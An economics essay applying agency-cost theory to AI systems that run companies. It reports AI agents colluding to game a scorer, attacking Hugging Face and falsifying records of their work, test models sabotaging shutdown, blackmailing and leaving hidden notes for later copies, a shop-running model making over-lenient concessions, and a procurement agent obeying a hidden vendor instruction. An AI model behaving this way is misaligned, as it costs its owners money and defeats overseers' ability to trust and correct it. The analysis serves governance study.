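# Agency costs when corporate managers are AI systems

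## Jensen and Meckling's three agency costs

Agency costs are the costs of having someone else make decisions on your behalf. Economists use the term mostly for companies, where hired managers sometimes choose differently from how the shareholders who own the business would have chosen. These costs are usually divided into the three kinds that Jensen and Meckling (1976) described in *Theory of the Firm*: the owners' spending on watching and restricting the manager, the manager's spending on guarantees of good conduct, and the value that the owners lose in spite of both. Jensen and Meckling had human managers in mind, but a company run by an AI system would still be delegating its decisions, and it would still have to pay for supervision and absorb mistakes. Some of the costs might shrink or disappear, while others might grow, including those of telling the system what to do, testing it, and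 depending on the company that supplies it.

### Ownership and control

A shareholder in a large company owns a claim on whatever is left after the company has paid its staff, suppliers and lenders. She bears the risk of the business, but managers make almost all the decisions, even though most of the money at stake belongs to other people. Economists call this the separation of ownership and control. In 1776 Adam Smith worried that the directors of joint-stock companies would hardly watch over other people's money with the "anxious vigilance" that partners give to their own. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means popularised the same worry in 1932.

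The arrangement persists because both sides benefit. A founder with a profitable project but too little money can carry it out with other people's capital, and investors with no time or talent for running a business can still own part of one. Fama and Jensen (1983) attribute its survival partly to this specialisation and partly to separating the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve them and check the results, a practice they found in organisations as different as financial mutuals and nonprofits. In a corporation, managers propose decisions and the board approves them.

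### What the three costs are

Jensen and Meckling start from a contract in which one or more people, the principals, hire another person, the agent, to do something for them and give the agent some authority to make decisions. Shareholders, acting through a board, are principals, and a chief executive is their agent. If both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes make decisions that the principals would not have made. Even an honest manager will sometimes do this if the manager likes some things that the shareholders pay for.

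The principals can respond by spending money on supervision, which Jensen and Meckling call monitoring expenditures. Their ninth footnote says that monitoring includes the principal's efforts to control the agent through budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules, as well as measuring or observing what the agent does. Under this 1976 definition, an annual audit, a rule that any purchase above a million dollars needs the board's consent, and a bonus tied to the share price are all monitoring. So are most of the measures a company would use to control an AI system, such as spending caps, lists of permitted actions and approval steps, which restrict the system as well as observing it.

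Bonding expenditures are what the agent pays to guarantee that he will not harm the principals, or to ensure that they are compensated if he does. A manager might promise in his contract to have a public accountant audit the books, post a bond against his own malfeasance, or accept limits on what he may decide alone. Such limits cost the company money even when the manager is honest, because they also keep him from taking some profitable opportunities. An audit can count as either a monitoring or a bonding expenditure, depending on whether the principals or the manager undertakes to provide it.

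Because neither side can ensure perfect decisions at no cost, some of the agent's decisions will still differ from those that would be best for the principals. The residual loss is the money value of what the principals lose as a result. Jensen and Meckling specify in their eighth footnote that it is measured after the principal and the agent have done the optimal amount of monitoring and bonding. So when monitoring is worth its cost, the residual loss is smaller than the loss an unmonitored manager would cause. It also depends on the price of monitoring. If auditing becomes cheaper, owners buy more of it and the residual loss falls, even though the manager's preferences haven't changed. A failure rate that researchers measure on an unsupervised AI system in a laboratory therefore gives a board some evidence about the unmonitored loss, but much less about the loss that would remain in a company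 with sensible controls.

Agency costs are the sum of monitoring expenditures, bonding expenditures and the residual loss. Jensen and Meckling include the non-monetary burdens of monitoring and bonding, so some agency costs may never appear as payments. They also observe that agency costs arise wherever people cooperate, such as when two people write a paper together, and that they occur at every level of a company's management and in its contracts with suppliers, customers and creditors. Their own analysis is limited to owners and top managers.

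### The owner who sells a share

To show where the costs come from, Jensen and Meckling build a small model around one person who owns a company outright and also runs it. She takes part of her reward in money and part in perquisites, benefits that she enjoys at the company's expense. Their examples run from office furnishings and charitable gifts to buying supplies from friends and having "a larger than optimal computer to play with". Some spending of this sort earns its keep, since a decent office helps people work, so only the excess counts. Let X stand for the quantities of all these items, C(X) for their cost and P(X) for what they add to the company's value. The net benefit is B(X) = P(X) − C(X), and it peaks at some level X*. Going beyond X* costs the company

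F = B(X*) − B(X),

and F is the measure of perquisites in the model. Write V̄ for the value of the company when F is zero. Each dollar of perquisites then takes a dollar off that value, so that V = V̄ − F.

Jensen and Meckling's model makes several simplifying assumptions. There are no taxes, the outside shares carry no votes, and the manager's salary is constant. There is only one decision about investment and finance, so nobody builds a reputation over time. Jensen and Meckling also start by ruling out debt, monitoring and bonding and holding the company's size constant, but they relax these restrictions later.

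As sole owner, she both enjoys her perquisites and pays for them in full, so nobody loses by them. She adds to them until the last dollar spent gives her as much satisfaction as a dollar in her pocket would. At that point she spends F* on perquisites, and the value of the company is V* = V̄ − F*.

Now she sells a fraction 1 − α of the shares to outsiders, keeps the fraction α, and stays on as manager. A dollar of perquisites still reduces the company's value by a dollar, but her own holding loses only α dollars. A dollar's worth of office furniture costs her 95 cents if she keeps 95 percent of the shares and 50 cents if she keeps half. She therefore spends more on perquisites, up to the point where the last dollar spent is worth only α dollars to her. Perquisites rise from F* to F′, and the value of the company falls from V* to V′.

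Who bears that fall depends on what the buyers expect. Suppose, with figures invented for this one purpose, that V̄ is 100, that she takes perquisites of 4 as sole owner, and that she takes 8 once she has sold half. Buyers who believed that she would go on as before would pay half of 96, or 48, for shares that turn out to be worth half of 92, or 46. Buyers who see what is coming pay 46. Jensen and Meckling state the general result as a theorem: for a fraction 1 − α of the company, outsiders pay only 1 − α times the value they expect it to have once the manager has changed her behaviour. The proof is short. At a lower price the seller would be giving value away, at a higher price the buyers would be overpaying, and so the only price acceptable to both is (1 − α)V′. Add the shares she has kept, and her wealth after the sale is

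(1 − α)V′ + αV′ = V′.

In the example, the seller has 46 in cash and 46 in shares after the sale, a total of 92, down from 96. She bears the whole drop of V* − V′.

Since nobody in the model can yet monitor or bond, this drop in value is both the residual loss and the total agency cost. The seller loses less than the full amount because she enjoys the extra perquisites. Jensen and Meckling therefore distinguish gross agency costs, the full fall in value, from net agency costs, the amount by which she is worse off. When the manager is a machine that may enjoy nothing, it becomes unclear whether perquisites are a transfer to the manager or a waste.

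Under the theorem, the founder bears the agency costs, so she has a reason to keep them down. This helps explain why companies would supply audited accounts even if no law required it. But the theorem assumes that buyers' forecasts are right on average across companies. Investors have long experience with human managers and almost none with AI managers. If their forecasts for AI-managed companies were too optimistic on average, the buyers would bear part of the loss themselves. This follows from the theorem's premises, but it hasn't been tested because too few companies are managed by AI.

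Jensen and Meckling use perquisites as a convenient way to model the conflict, but they warn that perquisites are only part of it. They think the most important conflict is probably over effort. As a manager's stake shrinks, she has less reason to look for new ventures or learn about new technologies, and the company may end up worth far less than it could have been.

Another part of the cost takes the form of growth that never happens. A founder who needs outside money to expand stops before the point at which one more dollar of investment adds exactly a dollar of value, because each expansion dilutes her stake and brings more perquisites with it. At her stopping point

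(ΔV̄ − ΔI) = (1 − α′)ΔF,

where ΔI is a small addition to investment, ΔV̄ the value it would add if perquisites were zero, ΔF the perquisites that come with it, and α′ the share she has left. The right-hand side is positive, so some investments that would have paid for themselves go unmade. An outsider reading the accounts would find no trace of them.

### Monitoring and bonding in the model

Once shareholders can supervise the manager, the perquisites she is able to take depend on how much they spend, M, as well as on her share. Jensen and Meckling write this as F(M, α) and assume diminishing returns: each extra dollar of monitoring cuts perquisites, but by less than the dollar before it. The monitoring itself comes out of the company's value dollar for dollar. The value of the company is then

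V = V̄ − F(M, α) − M.

The founder agrees to supervision voluntarily. If she gives outsiders a contractual right to monitor her, they pay more for their shares, and in a competitive market she receives the whole gain, net of monitoring costs. She gives up some perquisites in exchange, so her welfare rises by less than her wealth. She ends up in the same position whether shareholders pay an auditor to monitor her or she pays for the audit herself as a form of bonding, as long as the two methods restrain her equally well. Shareholders who expect to pay for monitoring offer less for the shares, so she bears the cost either way.

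Such a contract provides for less monitoring than would maximize V, because the founder values her perquisites and gives them up only while the added wealth is worth more to her. Jensen and Meckling note in a footnote that if the contract left the outsiders' rights vague, the outsiders would push supervision further than she wants, and a founder who foresaw this might refuse any contract that allowed monitoring. Ambiguity about who may check what is therefore itself a source of agency costs.

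When the size of the company can vary as well, the total of gross agency costs is

A = (V* − I*) − (V″ − I″ − M″ − b″).

The first bracket is the company's value, net of investment, if supervision were free. The second is its net value in practice, after paying M″ for monitoring and b″ for bonding. The difference between them is the total cost of delegation, including the value lost because some investments were never made.

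### What makes agency costs large or small

In this model agency costs are positive whenever monitoring costs money, but Jensen and Meckling caution against concluding that the separation of ownership and control is therefore wasteful. They write that this would be like comparing a world where iron ore is scarce with one where it is free, and calling the first inefficient. Following the economist Harold Demsetz, they call this the "Nirvana" form of analysis. To show real inefficiency, a critic must identify a feasible alternative whose benefits exceed its costs, and then explain why it has not already displaced the corporation.

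The warning applies to both sides of the argument about AI managers. Sceptics may compare an AI manager that makes mistakes with a flawless executive, and enthusiasts may compare a self-indulgent chief executive with an AI that needs no supervision. Neither that executive nor that AI exists. The relevant comparison is between the total that shareholders would spend and lose under a human manager and the total under an AI one. Companies have not switched already at least partly because the technology is new.

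In section 2.6 of their paper, Jensen and Meckling list what makes agency costs larger in one company than in another. The costs depend partly on the manager's tastes and how easily she can indulge them instead of maximising value. Some businesses offer more temptation than others, and their example of a tempting one is the mint. Much of the remaining difference comes from the cost of supervision, which depends on how complex the business is and how widely it is spread. This includes the costs of measuring and evaluating the manager's performance, finding an index for her pay that moves with the owners' welfare, and writing and enforcing rules of conduct. None of these costs goes away when the manager is software, although the work involved may be quite different.

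Competition for the manager's job also limits how far she can stray from the owners' interests. Jensen and Meckling tie the size of agency costs directly to the cost of replacing her. The divergence will be small if the job takes little knowledge specific to the company, outsiders can easily judge her performance, and finding a successor is cheap. Owners can also sell the company, whole or in pieces, to people who would supervise it better. A single buyer with the talent to run it and the money to own all of it would eliminate the agency costs.

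Jensen and Meckling reject the claim, often made by economists including Milton Friedman, that competition in the product market forces managers to maximise value. They argue that competition will not drive a company out of business if all its competitors have agency costs at least as large as its own, and that the owners of a monopoly have as much to gain from restraining a manager as any other owners. But if some companies found managers with much lower agency costs, the others would lose that protection, and competition would matter in a way it does not in the 1976 account.

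### A numerical example

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between monitoring and loss. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

Suppose that a manager whom nobody watches would cost the company 10. This is the unmonitored loss, L₀. Monitoring of amount M reduces the loss to

L(M) = L₀/(1 + kM),

where k is the effectiveness of monitoring. With k = 1, the first million spent halves the loss from 10 to 5, the second brings it down to 3.33 and the third to 2.5. The returns diminish, as they do for F(M, α) in the 1976 model. Bonding has no entry of its own, and M can stand for spending by either side.

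The board wants the lowest sum of monitoring and loss:

T(M) = M + L₀/(1 + kM).

Differentiating with respect to M gives

T′(M) = 1 − kL₀/(1 + kM)².

The sum is lowest where this equals zero, that is, where one more dollar of monitoring saves exactly one dollar of loss. (The second derivative is positive, so the point is a minimum.) Then (1 + kM)² = kL₀, and

M = (√(kL₀) − 1)/k.

With L₀ = 10 and k = 1, the best amount of monitoring is √10 − 1, or about 2.16. The remaining loss is 10/√10, or about 3.16, so the total is about 5.32.

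| Monitoring (M) | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 2.16 | 3.16 | 5.32 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

The residual loss in this company is 3.16, and its agency costs are 5.32. The company would lose 10 if the board did nothing, but that figure is neither the residual loss nor the agency costs. To cut the loss to 1, the board would have to spend 9, which would bring the total back to 10.

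For other parameters, the remaining loss at the best level of monitoring is √(L₀/k), and the total cost is 2√(L₀/k) − 1/k. These formulas hold when kL₀ is greater than 1. Below that, even the first dollar of monitoring saves less than a dollar, so the cheapest option is not to monitor the manager and to bear the loss.

Unlike the 1976 model, the example counts perquisites as pure loss. In the model, the manager's enjoyment of them counts as a benefit, so the parties settle on less monitoring than would maximise the company's value. In the example, the board picks the value-maximising amount. The example also assumes that the board knows L₀ and k. The board can at least guess these for a human manager from the record of other companies, but it would have very little evidence for an AI manager.

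### AI managers in 2026

An AI manager is an AI system with delegated authority over a company's resources at the level of an executive. A system that only summarises board papers, or recommends a price to a person who then decides, is an adviser. Jensen and Meckling define agency as a contract between persons, and an AI system signs no contracts, so it is an agent only if their definition is extended. The extended definition still includes the source of agency costs, which is that delegated decisions may differ from what the principal would want. It no longer assumes that the agent pursues its own interests.

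Companies have so far given AI systems little authority beyond advising. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that in April Lloyds Banking Group became the first FTSE 100 company to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board, for planning agendas and for analysis before meetings. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in 2025 and gave a system called SKAI a vote on its board, an appointment that the country's financial regulator says breaches national law. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, has come closest to making an AI system a manager. In July, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the company planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million, give its AI control over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and double the revenue within six months.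 Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported on 9 November that the system was running three small digital businesses Skyfall had bought, with a human owner who sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Monthly revenue at one had grown by 127.7 percent, another was still 3 percent below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to assess. These figures come from Skyfall itself and cover only a few months, and agency costs cannot be calculated from revenue.

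The controls on the system are a good example of monitoring in the broad sense of the ninth footnote. Skyfall AI's launch announcement describes a "policy engine" that checks each proposed action against a set of rules, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. An owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and decide on larger ones herself. Writing those rules and answering those requests takes the owner's time, which should be counted alongside any revenue the system brings in. However, Skyfall both owns the businesses and builds the system, so its trial does not yet cover the ordinary case, in which shareholders would have to get their AI manager from another company.

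## Residual loss under AI managers

In Jensen and Meckling's 1976 model, the manager costs the shareholders money because she wants things that they pay for. An AI manager has no office to furnish and no friends to buy from, but it can still cause a residual loss on top of the cost of supervising it. Jensen and Meckling's definition of residual loss covers wrong decisions made for any reason, including misunderstanding the owners, which can cost them as much as exploitation.

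### Where the human loss comes from

Most of the perquisites listed in the 1976 paper require a body or a social life. Thick carpets, air conditioning and friendly relations with the staff are worth nothing to a program, so this part of the loss disappears. The list also includes an oversized computer, and an AI manager might still waste the company's money on computing by running a large model on every trivial decision. It might also grant favours, because developers train language models to be helpful to whoever is talking to them, and a manager trained this way may give the company's money to anyone who asks politely.

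A manager also benefits from avoiding effort, because she escapes the trouble and anxiety of running new ventures. Jensen and Meckling thought this was probably the larger problem. Software does not tire, and a board can have it work through the night for the price of the computing. But developers reward a system in training for results that a grader can see, and if the grader accepts work that only looks finished, the system learns to produce such work. The loss from avoided effort therefore disappears only if training teaches the system to actually do the work.

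Managers can also be too cautious, because each depends on one job while shareholders can spread their money over hundreds of companies. Suppose a project is equally likely to gain 30 million dollars or lose 20 million. It is worth 5 million on average, so diversified shareholders would want it, but a manager who expects the board to dismiss her after a loss may turn it down. An AI manager has no personal finances or career to protect, so it lacks this motive, but training can produce the same behaviour. If developers penalise visible mistakes more heavily than missed opportunities, the system may also decline the project, and shareholders would lose the same 5 million on average.

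A chief executive who plans to retire in three years has little reason to start a project that will pay off in ten, particularly if her bonus depends on this year's profit. An AI manager does not retire, and its horizon comes from its instructions and training. A target such as doubling revenue within six months, which Skyfall AI planned for its first business, gives it no reason to consider results after that. An AI agent whose budget is nearly spent can also be in a position like an executive's last year in office. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's test agents took part in an unauthorised break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes "recruiters" among them that looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to join experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. With so little budget left, those agents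 took risks they might have refused earlier, as a departing executive might.

Many managers would rather run a large company than a valuable one, since pay and prestige grow with size. An AI manager gains neither from size, so its counterpart to empire building would be to gather money, access or computing power because they help with almost any goal. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some of the agents in the July break-in gave the prospect of shared infrastructure or login credentials as a reason for joining. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarises the theoretical extreme, a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. If buyers cannot perfectly tell machines that copy themselves too readily from sound ones, the copiers take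 over and human consumption falls to zero. The result concerns a whole economy, and nobody has observed anything like it inside a company.

A manager can entrench herself, becoming hard to remove, by filling the board with friends or choosing projects that only she understands. A board can switch off a program without paying severance, but a company that has built its operations around one vendor's model may still find it hard to replace. The program might also resist being shut down. Hadfield and Koh cite safety tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and a Claude model tended to blackmail people who seemed about to shut it down. In another test, a Claude model tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself before an expected memory wipe. Experimenters staged these situations, so the results do not indicate how often an AI manager would behave this way in ordinary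 business. They do show that entrenchment is one of the problems that disappear only if training succeeds.

### Estimates of the human loss

Nobody can observe what a company would have been worth under a perfect manager, so economists infer the loss from something that managers or boards influence. Morellec, Nikolov and Schürhoff (2012), in *Corporate Governance and Capital Structure Dynamics*, inferred it from how much companies borrow. Interest payments reduce a company's taxes, yet many companies borrow much less than the tax saving seems to justify. In their model, the manager diverts part of the company's free cash and also decides how much it borrows. The manager has a reason to avoid debt, because interest payments leave less cash to divert. They estimated the amount of self-interest that best reproduces companies' actual borrowing, and found that agency costs averaging 1.5 percent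 of equity value were enough. If companies avoid debt for some reason that the model omits, this method will wrongly attribute the low borrowing to managers' self-interest.

Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, measured entrenchment with a model in which a board gradually learns how able its chief executive is and decides whether to keep her. Boards fire so few chief executives that the model fits the data only if the average board acts as if replacing one costs shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this perceived cost to entrenchment and calculates that shareholder value would rise by 3 percent if the perceived cost vanished and nothing else changed.

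Fraud is harder to estimate because much of it stays hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, an auditing firm that collapsed in 2002. These companies came under unusual scrutiny after the collapse. From the resulting increase in detection, the economists infer that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. They estimate that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 14 percent, and that corporate fraud destroys 1.6 percent of equity value annually.

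For a company worth $10 billion, the first two estimates come to one-time reductions in value of $150 million and $300 million. The fraud estimate is a yearly average across companies, most of which commit no fraud. The three probably also overlap, so adding them would be a mistake.

All three figures describe companies that already have boards, auditors and regulators, so they are closer to the residual loss than to the unmonitored loss L₀. A board should not compare them directly with the failure rate of an unsupervised AI system. A board that replaced a failing AI manager without hesitation could recover some of Taylor's 3 percent. But Taylor measured the reluctance of directors, who might become attached to a familiar AI system too.

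### The claim that an AI agent has no interests

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply Jensen and Meckling's theory to AI agents. They argue that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so it lacks the usual reason to diverge from the owners' interests. They attribute the residual loss that owners still suffer to gaps in specification, information and observation.

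The specification gap exists because principals cannot write down everything they want, and the agent pursues what they did write. An agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The information gap exists because the agent reads material the principal never sees and may act on something the principal would have rejected. The third gap, which economists call hidden action, exists because the principal sees the results but not the steps and reasoning behind them, unless somebody keeps a record.

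Human employees also follow bad targets to the letter and act on rumours. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that classical theory treats these problems as secondary to self-interest, but that for an artificial agent they are the whole problem. They conclude that incentive pay cannot help, so the principal must rely on human review and on limits built into the agent. They present this as a synthesis of existing theory and note that nobody has yet measured how much harm an unreviewed action does in a real deployment.

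A board needs to know whether an AI manager makes only honest mistakes or pursues an end of its own. If the mistakes are honest, they will not consistently favor any one outcome, and the manager's records will be truthful. A manager pursuing its own end will make errors that tend to favor that end, and it may have a reason to falsify the records the board relies on.

Hadfield and Koh are less willing to assume that AI agents have no goals of their own. They argue that developers build these agents to optimise, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They compare training to an incomplete contract, in which the designer rewards some results but cannot foresee every case. One model that researchers had trained to write insecure code later suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. The evidence on whether language models have preferences at all is mixed. Some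 experiments find choices consistent with maximising a stable set of preferences, while other work disputes that the preferences are stable. Choices that shifted with the wording of a question would hardly count as interests, but they would still diverge from what the owners wanted in ways that would be hard to predict.

### Tests of the premise

"Interests" may refer to feelings, and these experiments cannot establish whether a system has any. It may also refer to goals that a system pursues although nobody assigned them. Such goals would cost the shareholders money whether or not the system had feelings.

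Anthropic has let its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the original instructions, which were to "generate profits" by stocking popular products and included a warning that the system would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. In the first phase the shop lost money, and employees talked the system into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The system could always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had better tools for comparing suppliers. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, added no special defences against manipulation. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

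Anthropic also appointed a second AI system as the shop's chief executive, to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. After the appointment, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items fell by half. But the executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which gave up the entire revenue from a sale. Anthropic concluded that the business may have begun to make money despite its chief executive.

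The company suspects that many of the failures came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the model running the shop did have a goal that the shop's owner never assigned. Its developers had trained it to please people before anyone asked it to make a profit, and the two aims conflicted whenever a customer wanted a bargain. The developer also owned the shop in this trial, but in an ordinary company the shareholders would bear the cost of a tendency that an outside developer had trained into the model.

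Anthropic's employees tried to trick the AI systems for fun, which customers seldom do to executives. But executives do deal with suppliers, lobbyists and people selling companies, who are more patient and have more to gain. People also protected the shop from the AI systems' mistakes. Both systems were ready to agree a price in advance for a large quantity of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. The trial therefore shows that AI systems can still try to please people after being told to make profits, but it gives little indication of how much this would cost a large company.

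Language models have also played the chief executive of a financial institution. In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti and colleagues (2024) gave nine models a scenario in which the company could repay its debts by misusing its customers' assets. They varied the preferences, incentives and constraints in the scenario and used logistic regression to measure the effect of each change. In the basic version, the models differed widely in their willingness to misuse the assets. Changes in risk aversion, expected profits and the regulatory environment generally shifted their choices as economic theory predicts.

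This complicates the argument that incentives don't affect AI agents. None of the models stood to gain or lose anything, yet descriptions of gains and risks changed what they did, presumably because they had learned from text how people respond to incentives. The experiment provides less evidence about whether AI agents pursue ends they weren't assigned, since a system that takes money from customer accounts to save the company may be serving its employer too zealously. It was also a written exercise with models from 2024, and models may behave differently with real accounts, where they would act through many smaller steps.

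In the July 2026 break-in, AI agents attacked real systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must break into a target program through a specified weakness. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of this traffic was about how to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it. In their recorded reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical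 and outside their assigned tasks.

Most of this is compatible with the claim that AI agents have no interests. The agents may have learned in training to seek high scores, and when they couldn't earn a score honestly, they looked for another way to get it. On this reading, the incident is a very large specification gap. METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation is a conjecture.

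The cooperation is harder to explain this way. Some agents risked their own scores by volunteering for experiments to produce information for the group, and METR noticed a general inclination to help "peers". Nobody had assigned that goal, and an agent concerned only with its own score would have had no reason to adopt it. However, many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen an answer obtained by cheating and expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway.

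At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent, contained false records of what the agent had done, though METR found only small tests of the technique. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports that the agents were targeting the automated scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This offers a board little reassurance, because most of what it knows about an AI manager would probably come from automated reports.

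The figures do not give a failure rate for AI managers, because METR studied only agents that had found the message board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched. The main model involved was an internal one, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. But executives can easily face a similar situation, with a target they cannot meet honestly and a measure of success they can influence, and human managers sometimes respond by falsifying the accounts. After July 2026, a board has little reason to assume that an AI manager would never do the same.

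### Transfer and waste

Human managers benefit from some of the costs they impose on shareholders. In the earlier example, a founder who sold half of her company increased her perquisites from 4 to 8, and the company's value fell from 96 to 92. The first extra dollar of perquisites was worth about a dollar to her and the last was worth 50 cents, so the increase was worth between 2 and 4 to her. If the value of each additional dollar declined at a steady rate, the increase was worth 3. The gross agency cost is then 4, but the net cost is only 1 because the manager gained the other 3.

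Shareholders can recover part of such a transfer. A manager who enjoys her office will usually accept a somewhat lower salary, and Jensen and Meckling include some fringe benefits in the best pay package because the manager values them at more than they cost.

An AI manager accepts no pay cut in exchange for getting its way. If it wastes 4, the manager and the owners together lose the full 4, so gross and net agency costs are the same. The exception would be a system that had welfare of its own and benefited from acting against the owners' interests, but nobody has established that any existing system is like this. Even a system with welfare would gain nothing from its honest mistakes.

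Other people may still gain. The employees who bought cheap tungsten cubes presumably enjoyed them, and a supplier who overcharges an AI purchasing agent receives what the company loses. These are largely transfers for society as a whole, but the shareholders lose money and recover none of it through a lower salary for the manager. The numerical example with L₀ and k counts every divergence as a loss, so it fits an AI manager better than a human one.

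### Errors that repeat and compound

Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the information gap with an agent that buys supplies for a manufacturer and may spend up to 50,000 rupees on each order. The agent reads a vendor's web page containing a hidden instruction to treat all quotes from a rival as unavailable. It obeys, and buys from the remaining vendor forty times at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. A dishonest vendor would have had to bribe a human buyer to get the same result.

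If every order was for the full 50,000 rupees, the fair price was about 41,700, and the company overpaid by about 8,300 each time. One such mistake would hardly matter, but forty cost about 333,000 rupees. As Darapaneni and colleagues put it, a clerk who misreads a page makes one bad order, whereas the agent repeats the mistake until someone corrects the page or stops the agent.

Repetition need not increase the average loss. If forty clerks each place one order, with an independent one in forty chance of getting it wrong, one order will be bad on average, and the chance that all forty will be bad is practically zero. If a single system has a one in forty chance of misreading the page that governs all forty orders, the average is still one bad order, but one time in forty all forty orders will be bad. The company faces the same expected loss with far more risk, which matters if it has little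 cash or if the decisions are large and hard to reverse. Many companies that rely on the same model could suffer such a failure at the same time.

The same regularity can also help the owners. Forty identical overpayments are easier to notice than forty unrelated mistakes, and one correction prevents any more of them. A review after ten orders instead of forty would have prevented three quarters of the loss, so the size of the loss depends heavily on how many actions the AI takes before the company reviews them.

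Delegation adds a different kind of error. An AI manager may pass a task to another agent, which divides it among several more, and each handover can lose part of what the owners wanted. If each handover, or hop, loses a share ε of the intention that reached it, the share lost after k hops is

1 − (1 − ε)^k,

where k is the number of hops and not the effectiveness of monitoring. With ε = 0.03 and five hops, 0.97 multiplied by itself five times is about 0.859, so the chain loses about 14 percent. With ten hops it loses about 26 percent.

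The 3 percent figure is only illustrative, and the formula assumes that no agent corrects another's misunderstanding. If a check at each hop removed half of the error, ε would fall to 0.015 and the loss over five hops to about 7 percent. Human companies also have chains of command. Jensen and Meckling note that a chief executive depends on divisional vice-presidents whom she cannot fully control and who use some of the company's resources for their own ends. An AI chain could therefore be better or worse than a human one, depending on its length and how much is lost at each hop.

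Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that no agent should pass on wider authority than it received, and that at least one agent in the chain should check its work against an independent source. Such independence may be hard to arrange. In Anthropic's shop, the chief executive and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, so the executive approved concessions it was meant to prevent. In the July break-in, chains of delegation formed without a person setting them up. METR found that nine of thirty randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

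### Whether abler agents cost more

People disagree about whether the residual loss would grow or shrink as AI managers became more capable. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that increasingly capable systems could gradually take control away from the people they were supposed to serve, partly by pursuing measurable goals that differ from what those people want. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this is a claim about agency, and that decades of economic research on agency do not show the problems becoming much worse when agents are smarter than their principals. Everyday experience seems to support him, since people hire lawyers and surgeons who know far more than they do, and usually prefer the more capable ones.

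In *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic literature and found little to confirm Christiano's fear, but they also thought it offered little reassurance. Its models rarely consider an agent much more capable than its principal. Typically the agent knows a fact that the principal does not, but the principal understands what the agent might do and writes the contract accordingly. Most of this work therefore does not cover an agent that could think of actions no one had anticipated. The models also tend to assume that somebody will enforce the contract. A lawyer's client, for example, can rely on courts and professional bodies staffed by other lawyers.

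A standard textbook model of hidden effort helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that honest work succeeds with probability p and costs the agent c in effort. Without the work, the agent can still produce something that passes for success with probability q, which is lower than p. The principal sees only apparent success and pays a bonus w for it. The agent owns nothing, so the principal cannot fine it for failure. Honest work is worth the agent's while if

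pw − c ≥ qw,

so the smallest bonus that works is w = c/(p − q). The agent then receives, beyond the cost of its effort,

pw − c = qc/(p − q).

Economists call this surplus the agent's rent. With p = 0.8, q = 0.4 and c = 1, the rent is 1. A more capable agent that finds the work half as costly receives a rent of only 0.5, so the principal benefits from its ability. But if c stays at 1 and the agent gets better at faking, raising q from 0.4 to 0.6, the rent rises to 3. An agent that improved in both ways would receive 1.5, still more than the original 1.

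On this model, Hanson is right that greater ability does not in general make agency more expensive. The model also leaves room for Carlier and Davidson's doubt, because whether ability raises agency costs depends on whether the agent gets better at passing off bad work faster than the principal gets better at spotting it, and because the model assumes that the principal knows both probabilities. An AI manager draws no bonus, so a board would never pay this rent. If the system tended to fake its results, the board would instead lose money on the faked work it accepted, and a higher q would increase that loss.

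When an agent is more capable than its principal, the principal can have other capable agents compete with it or check its work. This works for lawyers, partly because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to expose a weak argument. It would work less well if the checking agents helped the agent they were meant to check. OpenAI's test agents were supposed to be separate, but many of them cooperated as soon as they found a way.

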